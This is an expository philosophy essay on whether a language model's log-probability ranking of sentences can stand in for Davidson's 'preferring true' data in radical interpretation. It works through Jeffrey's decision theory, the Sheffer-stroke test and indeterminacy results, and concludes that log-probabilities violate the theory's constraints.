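# Does a Language Model's Ranking of Sentences Show What It Wants True, What It Believes, or What Is Likely to Be Said?

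## What does a language model's sentence ranking measure?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's successive pieces gives a probability for the whole sentence, and any set of sentences can be ranked by this probability. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) considered a different ranking, based on which sentences a speaker would rather have true. He proposed that an observer who knew this ranking could work out what the speaker believes, wants and means.

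Both orderings are ranked lists of sentences, so it is easy to treat one as the other and infer that a model believes a sentence it ranks highly, or even wants it to be true. Whether that inference is ever justified depends first on what the number the model assigns to a sentence measures.

### From tokens to a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list, such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Given the text so far (the context), the model assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. A separate program then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

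That is nearly the whole definition. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, define a language model informally as a collection of such conditional probabilities, one distribution for every possible preceding string, with a special symbol that marks the end of the text. The probability of a longer string then comes from the chain rule of probability: take the probability of the first token, multiply by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Written with logarithms, for a string of tokens $y_1 \dots y_T$ in a context $c$, the rule is

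$$\log p(y_1 \dots y_T \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid c,\, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

The left-hand side is the string's log-probability. Adding logarithms is more convenient than multiplying many small probabilities, because the product becomes too small to handle. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking, since a larger probability always has a larger logarithm.

Suppose the context is "The traveller walked up to the baggage desk and said:" and the sentence is "My luggage is lost." With invented probabilities, and with natural logarithms, the sum runs like this:

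| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| My | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| luggage | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| is | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| lost | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| . | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| **Whole string** | **0.0002** | **−8.52** |

So the sentence has a two in ten thousand chance of coming next, which is quite high for one sentence among all that could follow. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean higher probability.

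The full stop matters more than it might seem. Without it the product is 0.0005, and that is the probability that the traveller's words begin with "My luggage is lost", which includes the cases where she goes on "in Denver" or "again". If the question is about a complete text and not just a complete sentence, the calculation needs one more factor, for the end-of-text symbol. (Cotterell and colleagues remark that many authors leave this factor out, and count it as an error.)

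They also point out that a model can meet the definition without giving all its probability to finite sequences. Take a "language model" for coin tosses in which the first toss is heads or tails with equal probability. After heads, every later toss is heads. After tails, each further step is equally likely to be another tails or the end. Every step is a proper probability distribution, yet only half of the total probability goes to finite sequences. The other half goes to the endless sequence of heads. The finite strings can still be ranked, since each has a probability, but the example shows how little the definition requires. It constrains how next-token probabilities add up and places no condition on what the strings are about.

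### This string, next, in this context

The −8.52 is the logarithm of the probability that exactly these words come next after exactly that opening. Each part of that description matters.

The sentence's probability depends on the context. After "The teacher turned to the blackboard and said:", the same five tokens might have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.40. Their product is 0.0000008 and the log-probability is −14.04, so the sentence is 250 times less probable than before, even though the facts about the luggage haven't changed.

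Rewording a sentence changes its probability, even if the meaning stays the same. The traveller could just as well say "My suitcase is missing." at the desk, but that is a different string with its own probability. The model's probability is spread over strings, so any probability given to one way of reporting a fact is unavailable to another.

Each sentence also competes with every other string that could come next. The alternatives to "My luggage is lost." include "Excuse me" and "Where do I queue?", but not the sentence's being false. This is the clearest formal difference between an utterance likelihood (how probable it is that a sentence is produced in a given context, whether or not it is true) and a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1). Someone with coherent credences who is 90 per cent sure that her luggage is lost is 10 per cent sure that it isn't. But the probabilities of the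 strings "My luggage is lost." and "My luggage is not lost." can both be tiny, and they need not add up to one.

### Base models, post-trained models, and who can see the numbers

A model's training determines whose utterances its probabilities describe. Developers train a base model only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote, so its probabilities estimate how a document with a given beginning would go on. After a question about the capital of France, it may well put a good deal of probability on a second question, since questions often come in lists. Developers make a post-trained model by training a base model further on instructions, human ratings or scored answers. The post-trained model still computes a probability for each next token, and the chain rule still applies, but after the same question nearly all the probability goes to strings that answer it. Its probabilities are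 better read as the chances that this particular system will produce a given reply.

Most commercial models are post-trained, and many of the newest also generate reasoning before they reply. The probability of each token in the reply then depends on that particular reasoning as well as on the user's question. A sentence's probability given the question alone is no longer easy to compute, because it requires averaging over all the reasoning the model might have generated first.

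Outsiders often cannot get even the conditional probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 lists log-probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra does not support. For the rest of that family, OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol lacks that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies that these three can still return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning.

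Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. Later, a user on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the newer models returned no log-probabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply said that this is intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. According to xAI's *Inference API*, Grok 4.20 and newer models silently ignore requests for the most likely tokens and their log-probabilities. Anthropic offers a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface run on its Claude models, but the log-probability field is always empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

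Even when a company supplies log-probabilities, they are not quite the ones needed to rank sentences. OpenAI attaches them to the model's own messages, so they cover only the text the model has just generated and a few runners-up at each step. (Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives a limit of 20 candidates.) A researcher can't submit "Malaria has been eradicated" and get its log-probability, and if one of its words falls outside the top candidates, no number is available for that word. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid this problem because whoever runs a model can read off the probability of any token after any text. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, for example, gives instructions for running that Chinese model on one's own machine.

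### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson started with a person who hears a wholly unknown language. He used the term "radical interpretation" for working out what a speaker's words mean, and what the speaker believes and wants, from evidence that doesn't assume detailed knowledge of any of these. Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson set out the programme in 1973, and that the philosopher David Lewis restated it a year later as the puzzle of working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Davidson allowed his interpreter only facts about behaviour.

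The difficulty is that the interpreter knows neither what the speaker's words mean nor what he believes. In the stock example, which Davidson took from W. V. Quine, a rabbit runs past and a native speaker calls out "Gavagai!". He may mean that there is a rabbit and believe that there is one, or he may mean that there is a cat and have mistaken the rabbit for one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes Davidson's description of holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", what the words mean and what the speaker believes. The interpreter can observe only their combined effect.

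Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically and is largely right about the world, believing roughly what she would believe in his position. By holding those beliefs fixed, she can work out what his sentences mean and interpret "Gavagai!" as a remark about a rabbit.

On Davidson's view, charity is a requirement for interpretation rather than a kindness, because someone in whose behaviour no consistency can be found has no thoughts to interpret. The interpreter doesn't have to agree with the speaker about everything. If what she knows of his history makes a false belief the more reasonable one to ascribe to him, she ascribes it.

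In this first version, the evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. Davidson later took a different attitude as basic, preferring one sentence true to another, because he thought an interpreter could work out the speaker's desires from it as well as their beliefs and meanings.

### Three relations to a sentence

A speaker can be related to a sentence in three ways. She may be *likely to say it* in a given situation. She may *hold it true*, meaning that she believes it is true, whether or not she ever says it. And she may *prefer it true*, meaning that she would rather have this sentence be true than another one.

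Belief and desire are different attitudes, and Chalmers points out that it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that an earthquake or a war has happened or has it as a goal. Believing something also differs from being likely to say it. Chalmers notes that people keep their beliefs while they sleep, and a sleeper who believes that Paris is the capital of France has almost no chance of saying so.

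In the baggage desk example, it is eight in the morning and the traveller's suitcase has not come off the belt. She is honest, can add, and reads the newspapers. The table below shows how four sentences might rank for her, with 1 as the highest rank. The middle column ranks them by credence, because holding a sentence true doesn't come in degrees.

| Sentence | Likely to say it | Holds it true | Prefers it true |
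|---|---|---|---|
| "Two plus two is four" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Malaria has been eradicated" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| "My luggage is lost" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Good morning" | 1 | no rank | no rank |

She is likely to greet the clerk and then report the loss, and unlikely to mention arithmetic or malaria. She is surer of the arithmetic than of anything else on the list. She is fairly sure her luggage is lost, though it may arrive on the next flight, and she knows that malaria is still around. She would most like it to be true that malaria has ended, which would be wonderful, and least like it to be true that her suitcase is lost, which is a nuisance. The sum ranks between them because she has nothing to gain or lose from it.

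Without the greeting, the third column is the first in reverse order. That reversal is specific to this scene, and the columns would be related differently in an arithmetic lesson. But even one such scene shows that we can't infer one of these orders from another without knowing more about the speaker and the occasion.

"Good morning" is neither true nor false, even when we know who says it and when. Two of the other sentences need only those details to be true or false. "My luggage is lost" depends on the speaker and the time, and "Malaria has been eradicated" depends at least on the time, which is why Davidson treats truth as a property of a sentence together with a speaker and a time. "Good morning" isn't short for "This is a good morning", since people also say it on bad mornings. So the traveller can neither hold it true nor prefer it true, yet it is the most likely of the four to be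 said.

A language model given a description of this scene, up to the words "and said:", produces numbers for the first column. It produces them for the greeting and the sum, and also for questions, orders and unfinished phrases. An interpreter of Davidson's kind would want the other two columns. Can a ranking of sentences by log-probability replace either of them, and could such an interpreter find out what a speaker believes, wants and means from log-probabilities alone?

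## How does Davidson get beliefs, desires and meanings out of preferences among sentences?

An interpreter who watches what people choose has much the same problem as one who hears "Gavagai!". A choice results from belief and desire together, just as assent to a sentence results from belief and meaning together. Suppose a man takes an umbrella because he thinks it may rain and he minds getting wet. The interpreter can't tell from this choice alone whether the man is sure it will rain or hates getting wet so much that a slight chance of a shower is enough.

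Decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice, already had a way of separating belief from desire. Davidson wanted to extend it to separate out meaning too, and he explained how in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", a 1980 essay that appears with later changes in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

### Why holding true was not enough

Davidson started from the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s. Suppose a climber wants to see into the next valley. One mountain is easy to climb but may give no view, and another is hard but certain to give one. If he values the hard climb halfway between the easy climb with a view and the easy climb without one, he will choose the easy mountain when he thinks it more likely than not to give a view, and otherwise the hard one. So anyone who knows his values can learn something about his beliefs from the mountain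 he picks.

But an observer doesn't know his values either. Ramsey solved this problem by showing how to find, from choices alone, a proposition that the person thinks exactly as likely as its negation. The observer can then offer wagers on that proposition, as she would on a fair coin, to measure how much more the person values one outcome than another. Once she knows his values, she can work out his other credences.

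An interpreter can't use wagers if she doesn't know the speaker's language. "If the coin comes up heads, you win a horse" offers a wager only to a person who understands it that way, and she can't tell that he does until she has interpreted much of what he says. Experimenters meet a milder form of the problem even when they share a language with their subjects. Flaten (2020), in *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation*, recalls a question that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, 72 per cent of subjects chose saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance of no deaths, most people took the gamble.

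Davidson's earlier evidence was which sentences a speaker holds true. This evidence doesn't depend on wagers, but it is all or nothing, and he came to think that an interpreter needs degrees of confidence. If she suspects that one sentence means that there is a patter on the roof and another means that it is raining, she should find that the speaker is more confident in the second when he is confident in the first. She relies mostly on such links to interpret words further from observation, because they show what the speaker counts as evidence for what. Holding a sentence true also has no direct connection with action. Davidson argues that an interpreter can have no reason to think that a speaker assents to a sentence without making assumptions about what he is trying to do, so interpretation has to take account of desire.

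Davidson settled on the attitude of preferring one sentence true to another. He had already named it in 1974, in a passage Flaten quotes, as the evidence a theory should ultimately use. An interpreter could know that a speaker would rather have one string of words true than another, and what events cause that preference, without knowing what either string means. The preference depends on the speaker's beliefs and desires and on what the sentences mean, so there is some hope of recovering all three from such preferences.

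### From desirability to credence

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey had published a decision theory without wagers in 1965. In his theory people have preferences among propositions, and the ranking is roughly a ranking of how welcome each would be as news. Davidson put uninterpreted sentences in the place of Jeffrey's propositions. Write prob(*s*) for the speaker's credence in a sentence *s*, and des(*s*) for its desirability, the value he expects if *s* is true. The desirability axiom applies to two sentences that he takes to be incompatible, so that prob(*s* and *t*) = 0, as long as prob(*s* or *t*) is not itself zero:

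$$\mathrm{des}(s \text{ or } t) = \frac{\mathrm{prob}(s)\,\mathrm{des}(s) + \mathrm{prob}(t)\,\mathrm{des}(t)}{\mathrm{prob}(s) + \mathrm{prob}(t)}$$

The desirability of "*s* or *t*" is thus the average of the desirabilities of *s* and *t*, weighted by how likely each sentence is to be true. If a letter contains either a job offer or a rejection, and you think a rejection is three times as likely, then the desirability of "it's an offer or a rejection" is a quarter of the desirability of an offer plus three quarters of the desirability of a rejection.

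Now let *t* be the negation of *s*. "*s* or not-*s*" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens; call it *T*. The two probabilities add up to one, so the axiom becomes

$$\mathrm{des}(T) = \mathrm{prob}(s)\,\mathrm{des}(s) + (1 - \mathrm{prob}(s))\,\mathrm{des}(\text{not-}s)$$

and solving for prob(*s*) gives

$$\mathrm{prob}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{des}(T) - \mathrm{des}(\text{not-}s)}{\mathrm{des}(s) - \mathrm{des}(\text{not-}s)}$$

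There is a credence on the left and nothing but desirabilities on the right. The whole method turns on this.

Following Jeffrey, we set des(*T*) at 0. Suppose that for the traveller at the baggage desk, "My luggage is lost" has a desirability of −1 and its negation has 4. Then her credence that it is lost is (0 − 4) / (−1 − 4) = 0.8. Because she already expects the loss, having it confirmed would be only slightly bad news, while hearing that the suitcase has turned up would be a great relief. The other two sentences in this table are Davidson's, and all the numbers are invented.

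| Sentence *s* | des(*s*) | des(not-*s*) | prob(*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My luggage is lost" | −1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" | 1 | −9,999 | 0.9999 |
| "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow" | 1 | −0.001 | about 0.001 |

Since des(*T*) is an average of des(*s*) and des(not-*s*), it can't lie below both or above both. So a speaker who fits the theory never ranks a sentence and its negation both above *T*. If rain tomorrow would be good news, a day without rain can't be good news as well.

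A sentence the speaker is certain of ranks level with *T*, even if it describes something he seems to value highly, because all the weight in the average falls on it. Davidson's example is that no meteor will strike him before he finishes his paragraph. He thinks he does not value this highly, because he is already practically certain of it. Learning it would give him little satisfaction, and he would pay almost nothing to have it guaranteed. He does feel strongly about the negation, that a meteor will strike him.

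A real interpreter would have none of these numbers. She would know only which of two sentences the speaker ranks higher, but that is enough to compare some of the speaker's credences. "No nuclear war" and "I find a quarter" rank equally, both above *T*, while the negation of the first ranks far below the negation of the second. Only a difference in probability can explain this, so the speaker must think that avoiding nuclear war is more likely than finding a quarter. Davidson says that with enough sentences to compare, the interpreter can build a scale of probability from such comparisons, and then a scale of desirability.

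The formula gives no answer when the speaker doesn't care whether a sentence is true. If he doesn't care whether a tossed coin lands heads, for example, then "heads", "not heads" and *T* all rank equally, and the fraction is 0/0. The interpreter can get round this by using compounds such as "heads, and my luggage arrives", which the speaker may well care about.

### The search for "not both"

To do all of this, the interpreter has to recognise negations, and at least one tautology, in a language she doesn't understand. She can work out the other words later, but she has to identify "not" first. Davidson needed three attempts to find a test for it, which Rabinowicz describes in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*.

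At Kirchberg in 1978, and in the original printing of the 1980 essay, Davidson proposed to look for the connective "neither … nor". Every other truth-functional connective (one for which the truth or falsity of the parts determines that of the whole sentence) can be defined from it, and "neither *p* nor *p*" means not-*p*. His test was whether the speaker prefers *p* to *q* exactly when he prefers not-*q* to not-*p*. Davidson knew that the test could fail, and hoped to confine it to sentences that are probabilistically independent (the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other). But the philosopher Isaac Levi proved that one can't identify those sentences from preferences of Jeffrey's kind.

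The test would fail even if it were limited to independent sentences. Finding a quarter has nothing to do with nuclear war, and a man might be slightly more pleased to hear that he will find a quarter than to hear that there will be no war, because he was already sure there would be none. The test would then imply that he prefers a nuclear war to not finding a quarter. Rabinowicz adds that "not both" would pass the test wherever "neither … nor" does, since "not both *p* and *p*" is also equivalent to not-*p*.

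In Oslo in the autumn of 1979, Davidson tried using the exclusive "or". He assumed that if a speaker prefers *p* to *q*, then "*p* or *q* but not both" ranks somewhere between them. The logician Stig Kanger, who was there, showed him that it doesn't have to. Rabinowicz gives an example that works like a wheel with three equal sectors, worth 0, 2 and 3. "It stops on 0 or 2" has a desirability of 1, and "it stops on 0 or 3" has a desirability of 1.5. If exactly one of these sentences is true, the wheel has stopped on 2 or 3, which has a desirability of 2.5, higher than that of either sentence.

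Kanger then published a two-page note with a more general result. Suppose *p* ranks above *q*, and let *x* be "*p* or *q* but not both". Davidson's assumption puts *x* between them or level with one of them. If *x* is below *p*, apply the assumption again to *p* and *x*. "*p* or *x* but not both" is equivalent to *q*, so *q* can't be below *x*, and the two must be level. Either way, *x* is level with *p* or with *q*. But *x* is also equivalent to "not-*p* or not-*q* but not both", so by the same reasoning it is level with one of the negations. So no speaker could put two sentences and their negations on four different levels, which people surely do all the time.

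Davidson presented the test he kept in Uppsala in the spring of 1980, with Kanger as his host and with some refinements from him. It looks for the Sheffer stroke, the connective "not both". Write ∘ for an unknown connective in the speaker's language. If ∘ means "not both", then *p*∘*p* means not-*p*, and *q*∘(*q*∘*q*) means "not both *q* and not-*q*", which is a tautology. In the slightly simplified form that Rabinowicz gives, the test has two parts:

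1. For all *p* and *q*, if *p* ranks above *q*∘(*q*∘*q*), then *p*∘*p* doesn't rank above it, and if *p* ranks below it, then *p*∘*p* doesn't rank below it.
2. For some *p* and *q*, *p*∘*p* and *q*∘*q* are on different levels.

Part 1 is the rule that a sentence and its negation can't both be on the same side of *T*, written without "not" or *T*. An interpreter who heard the traveller speak an unknown language would find some sentence *A* that ranks below *A*∘(*A*∘*A*) while *A*∘*A* ranks above *A*∘(*A*∘*A*), and would never find a sentence *A* for which *A* and *A*∘*A* are on the same side of *A*∘(*A*∘*A*). Part 2 rules out connectives such as "if … then", which would pass Part 1 trivially because "if *p* then *p*" is always true.

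Once the interpreter has identified "not both", she can use it to define the other logical connectives. (*p*∘*q*)∘(*p*∘*q*) means "*p* and *q*", and (*p*∘*p*)∘(*q*∘*q*) means "*p* or *q*". To find the speaker's word for "not", she looks for an expression that, when added to any sentence *s*, produces a sentence the speaker ranks level with *s*∘*s*.

Rabinowicz found that some wrong connectives still satisfy these two parts, including the "neither … nor" with which Davidson had begun. If ∘ means "neither … nor", then *q*∘(*q*∘*q*) is a contradiction. Contradictions have no desirability in Jeffrey's theory, so no sentence ranks above or below them, and Part 1 holds because it never applies. A third condition, that some sentence ranks at least as high as *q*∘(*q*∘*q*), fixes this by ensuring that the supposed tautology is in the ranking.

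With that addition, the Sheffer stroke is the only truth-functional connective that passes. But ∘ might not be truth-functional. It could mean "it is impossible that both" or "it is improbable that both", which Rabinowicz says Davidson never considered. Knowing which sentences the speaker holds true or false would settle which meaning is right, because someone who thinks *p* is false but possible accepts "not both *p* and *q*" without accepting that both together are impossible. Davidson chose to do without that information. Rabinowicz guesses that he may have found one kind of evidence more elegant than two, or thought the relation between holding true and degrees of belief was too unclear.

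The test is also circular. It works only if the speaker's preferences follow Jeffrey's rules, but those rules mention "or" and "not", so the interpreter can't check them until she has found the connectives. Preferences that follow other rules can pass the test too. A wishful speaker, for example, might rank every sentence by the best way it could turn out true. With "not both" in place of ∘, her preferences would meet all three conditions, because the best possible outcome always falls under either *s* or not-*s*, so one of them ranks level with *T* and neither ranks above it. The probability formula would then assign a credence of 1 or 0 to every sentence she ranks above or below its negation.

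Rabinowicz replies to both objections on Davidson's behalf that the interpreter can test her guess about ∘. She supposes that it means "not both" and checks whether the speaker's preferences then obey Jeffrey's rules throughout. If they don't, she tries another connective or looks for other data. This seems right, and the test would detect the wishful speaker. When two incompatible sentences differ in desirability, Jeffrey's rules require "one or the other" to rank strictly between them, but the wishful speaker would always rank it level with the better one.

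### From credences to meanings

At this point the interpreter has, in theory, a credence and a desirability for every sentence the speaker can form, but she doesn't yet know what any simple sentence means. Next she works out the rest of his logic. From patterns in what he is sure of and what he rejects, she can identify the words for "all" and "some", and with them how sentences divide into names and predicates. Davidson thinks the sign for identity should be easy to find, because someone who holds true "*a* = *b*" and "*a* is *F*" will also hold true "*b* is *F*", for almost any predicate *F*.

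Next she compares the speaker's credences with what is happening around him. If his credence in a sentence rises when the coffee is ready and falls when it isn't, she supposes, until she finds evidence against it, that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. Degrees of belief help here too, since his credence in a rain sentence should be close to 1 in an open downpour and lower when he half sees the rain through a dirty window. She is relying on charity, because she assumes that in plain cases what causes him to believe a sentence is also what makes it true.

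Predicates such as "is magnetic" have no such direct connection with what anyone can see. For these she uses conditional probabilities, which are how likely the speaker thinks one sentence is to be true, given that another is true. She can calculate them because she already knows which of his sentences are "and" sentences. She ends up with a theory that gives the conditions under which each of his sentences is true. It is modeled on the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for formal languages, with changes to handle words like "I" and "now". Once she knows what the sentences mean, she can work out what he believes and wants from their credences and desirabilities.

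Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky objected that neither children nor field linguists learn a language in this way. Davidson agreed, but he was asking whether beliefs, desires and meanings have enough structure for an interpreter to recover all three together from so little evidence. He offered the procedure as an argument that they do.

### How much does a ranking settle?

Whether Davidson can get beliefs and desires out of preferences depends on a representation theorem that he took over from Jeffrey's theory. It shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and desirabilities that would produce exactly those preferences. The theorem, due to Ethan Bolker, needs a very rich stock of propositions, closed under "and", "or" and "not" (a Boolean algebra). The stock must be atomless, which means that every consistent proposition in it has a stronger consistent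 one. It must also be complete, which means that for any set of propositions in it, even an infinite one, some single proposition is exactly as strong as all of them together.

Rabinowicz points out that the sentences of a language can't supply such a stock. Sentences are finite strings, so one could number them all, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no algebra with only that many members is both atomless and complete. The proof, which he owes to Sten Lindström, is short. Take a language with infinitely many simple sentences. Any consistent sentence contains only finitely many of them, so adding "and *p*", for some simple sentence *p* that it leaves out, gives a stronger consistent sentence. The stock is therefore atomless. Now go through all the simple sentences and for each one choose either it or its negation. If the stock were also complete, some sentence would be exactly as strong as that whole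 infinite list. But such a sentence would settle every simple sentence there is, and nothing could make it any stronger, which contradicts what we have just shown. Since all countable atomless algebras have the same structure, the result covers every one of them. (A language with finitely many simple sentences has the opposite fault: its stock is complete but not atomless.)

Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project, so far as it depends on Bolker's theorem, is doomed from the start. But he suggests that because Davidson never asked for perfect precision, the sentences of a rich language may be enough to find a speaker's credences approximately. Showing this would require a proof that the theorem still nearly holds for that many sentences, which he calls no trivial exercise. It may also matter that Jeffrey's proof uses the two assumptions only to show that suitable probabilities and desirabilities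 exist. An interpreter guided by charity already assumes that her speaker has credences and desires, and mainly wants to know which ones.

Unfortunately the ranking doesn't tell her that either, even if the theorem's assumptions all hold. Take any set of credences and desirabilities that fits a speaker's ranking, with des(*T*) = 0, and choose a number *c*. The following set fits equally well, provided that 1 + *c*·des(*s*) is positive for every sentence *s*:

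$$\mathrm{prob}'(s) = \mathrm{prob}(s)\,(1 + c\,\mathrm{des}(s)) \qquad \mathrm{des}'(s) = \frac{\mathrm{des}(s)}{1 + c\,\mathrm{des}(s)}$$

Suppose that the traveller also wonders whether the hotel has kept her room, and that nothing in her ranking is as bad as −10. With *c* = 0.1 the numbers come out like this:

| Sentence | prob | des | prob′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My luggage is lost" | 0.80 | −1 | 0.72 | −1.11 |
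| "My luggage is not lost" | 0.20 | 4 | 0.28 | 2.86 |
| "The hotel has kept my room" | 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 | 0.91 |
| "The hotel has not kept my room" | 0.25 | −3 | 0.175 | −4.29 |

Both versions satisfy the axiom and give the same order of desirability. But in the first she is surer that her luggage is lost than that she has a room, and in the second it is the other way round. Each sentence's probability multiplied by its desirability is the same in both versions. So we can use the ranking to compare credences between sentences on the same level, like the quarter and the war, but not in general between sentences on different levels.

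In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson present a trilemma for an interpreter who, like Lewis's, starts from all the physical facts about a speaker. They argue that every existing representation theorem either leaves the speaker's beliefs underdetermined, requires more than any real person's preferences can meet, or relies on facts the interpreter has no access to, and that some may have more than one of these problems. Jeffrey's theory has the first problem, which leaves meaning underdetermined too. Suppose one admissible assignment of credences gives two sentences 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the threshold for holding a sentence true is about 0.5, the speaker holds the first sentence true on one assignment and the second on the other. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter has to make the sentences she holds true come out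 true, so he ends up with two different interpretations of her language.

Theories that give more precise results need further assumptions or more kinds of data. Leonard Savage's theory derives a unique set of credences by assuming that people have preferences among acts whose result is the same however the world turns out. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later reduced the number of such acts to two, but even one would need to have the same result whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. The decision theorist James Joyce adds a separate relation of being more confident in one thing than in another, but that is what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences among conditionals, such as preferring "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" to "if it's beef, there will be beer". No choice of dinner could reveal that preference. Davidson's interpreter could put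 the two sentences to the speaker, but couldn't use the Sheffer-stroke test to identify this "if", because it isn't truth-functional.

One way to make the credences unique within Jeffrey's theory is to suppose that desirability has no upper or lower limit. Any *c* other than zero would then make 1 + *c*·des(*s*) negative for some sentence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have preferences without such limits, and see no reason why having beliefs at all should require them.

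Davidson knew that Jeffrey's theory leaves this indeterminacy, and he welcomed it. He expected some indeterminacy in interpretation and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade. That comparison seems to understate the problem. Switching temperature scales never changes which of two rooms is warmer, but the traveller's two sets of credences disagree about which of two things is more likely. Levi suggested that charity could rule out some interpretations, since the interpreter has her own view of what it would be sensible to believe at a baggage desk. Rabinowicz doubts that charity can help so early, before any simple sentence has a meaning for her, though he allows that she might revise her first steps later. Such revision looks like the best hope, but nobody in this dispute has shown that it would leave only harmless differences.

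### What the data must be like

Davidson's method assumes that the interpreter can tell when a speaker prefers one sentence true rather than another. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it puzzling how she could know whether a speaker picks a sentence because he wants it to be true or because he believes it, but they set the puzzle aside. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig notes that, for Davidson, even identifying which sentences a speaker holds true was only an intermediate stage, which the interpreter has to justify from behaviour. Identifying which sentences he prefers true presumably needs the same support. Davidson answers that if the interpreter picks out the wrong relation between the speaker and the sentences, the theory will produce nothing intelligible.

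He is right in at least one case. Suppose she mistakes a ranking by credence for a ranking by preference. Then *T* is at the top, and "the coin lands heads" and its negation are both below it, so the connective that means "not both" fails the test for having that meaning.

Log-probabilities, or anything else that might stand in for preferences, would need the following features for the method to start:

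- The items in the ranking are whole sentences that the speaker understands, and each is true or false once the speaker and the time are settled.
- The order shows which sentences the speaker would rather have true, and the interpreter can detect it without knowing what they mean.
- It belongs to one speaker at one time.
- It covers compounds as well as simple sentences. If *s* and *t* are in it, so are their negations and everything that "not both" can build from them, except contradictions.
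- Any two of these sentences are comparable, and if the speaker prefers *s* to *t* and *t* to *u*, he prefers *s* to *u*.
- Logically equivalent sentences rank level, however long or odd their wording, so all tautologies share one level.
- Some sentences rank above the tautologies and some below, and no sentence is on the same side of them as its own negation.
- When two sentences are incompatible and neither has a probability of zero, "one or the other" ranks between them, or level with both if they are level.
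- To get beyond the connectives, the interpreter must also see how the ranking changes over time, and which events in the speaker's surroundings cause the changes.

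## What happens when log-probabilities are put into Davidson's procedure?

A ranking by log-probability easily meets several of these requirements. Log-probabilities are numbers, so any two sentences can be compared and the order is transitive. A model assigns them to compound sentences as well as simple ones, and an interpreter can read them without understanding the sentences. The requirements about logic are harder to meet.

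Suppose the interpreter treats log-probabilities as desirabilities, and someone has told her which words mean "not" and "or", so she can go straight to the formula for credence. The log-probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Sentence | Log-probability | Measured from the tautology |
|---|---|---|
| "It is raining." | −9 | 26 |
| "It is not raining." | −12 | 23 |
| "It is raining or it is not the case that it is raining." | −35 | 0 |

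The sentence and its negation both rank above the tautology, which Jeffrey's theory forbids. The formula then gives

$$\mathrm{prob}(\text{rain}) = \frac{0 - 23}{26 - 23} = -\frac{23}{3}$$

which is no probability. For the negation it gives 26/3, so the two still add up to one, but neither lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't help to treat the *least* probable sentences as the preferred ones. Both sentences then rank below the tautology, which the theory also forbids, and the answer is −23/3 again.

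The result also depends on which tautology the interpreter uses as her zero. People sometimes say "If it rains, it rains." If that string has a log-probability of −11, the two weather sentences come out at 2 and −1, and the credence in rain is 1/3. If its log-probability is −10, the credence is 2/3. The two credences differ only because of how often people use a stock phrase, though both look reasonable. Davidson's theory ranks all tautologies equally, so the choice of tautology can't affect the credence.

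The clash with the theory would remain if real log-probabilities replaced the invented ones. In a given context, complete sentences exclude one another as the next thing said, so their probabilities add up to at most one. "It is not raining" has a log-probability of −12, or a probability of about 6 in a million, so at most 162,754 sentences can be at least as probable. There are infinitely many tautologies, so all but a finite number of them must rank below both weather sentences. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about grammar. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so infinitely many of them are less probable than any given ungrammatical string that a model gives a nonzero probability.

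An interpreter who had to identify the connectives herself would fail before reaching the formula. Davidson's test rejects a connective ∘ if some sentence *p* and its compound *p*∘*p* both rank above *q*∘(*q*∘*q*) for some sentence *q*. Whatever ∘ means, each sentence *q* gives a different string *q*∘(*q*∘*q*), and only finitely many of these strings can be at least as probable as *p* or *p*∘*p*. The rest rank below both, so the test rejects every connective in the language, including the one that means "not both".

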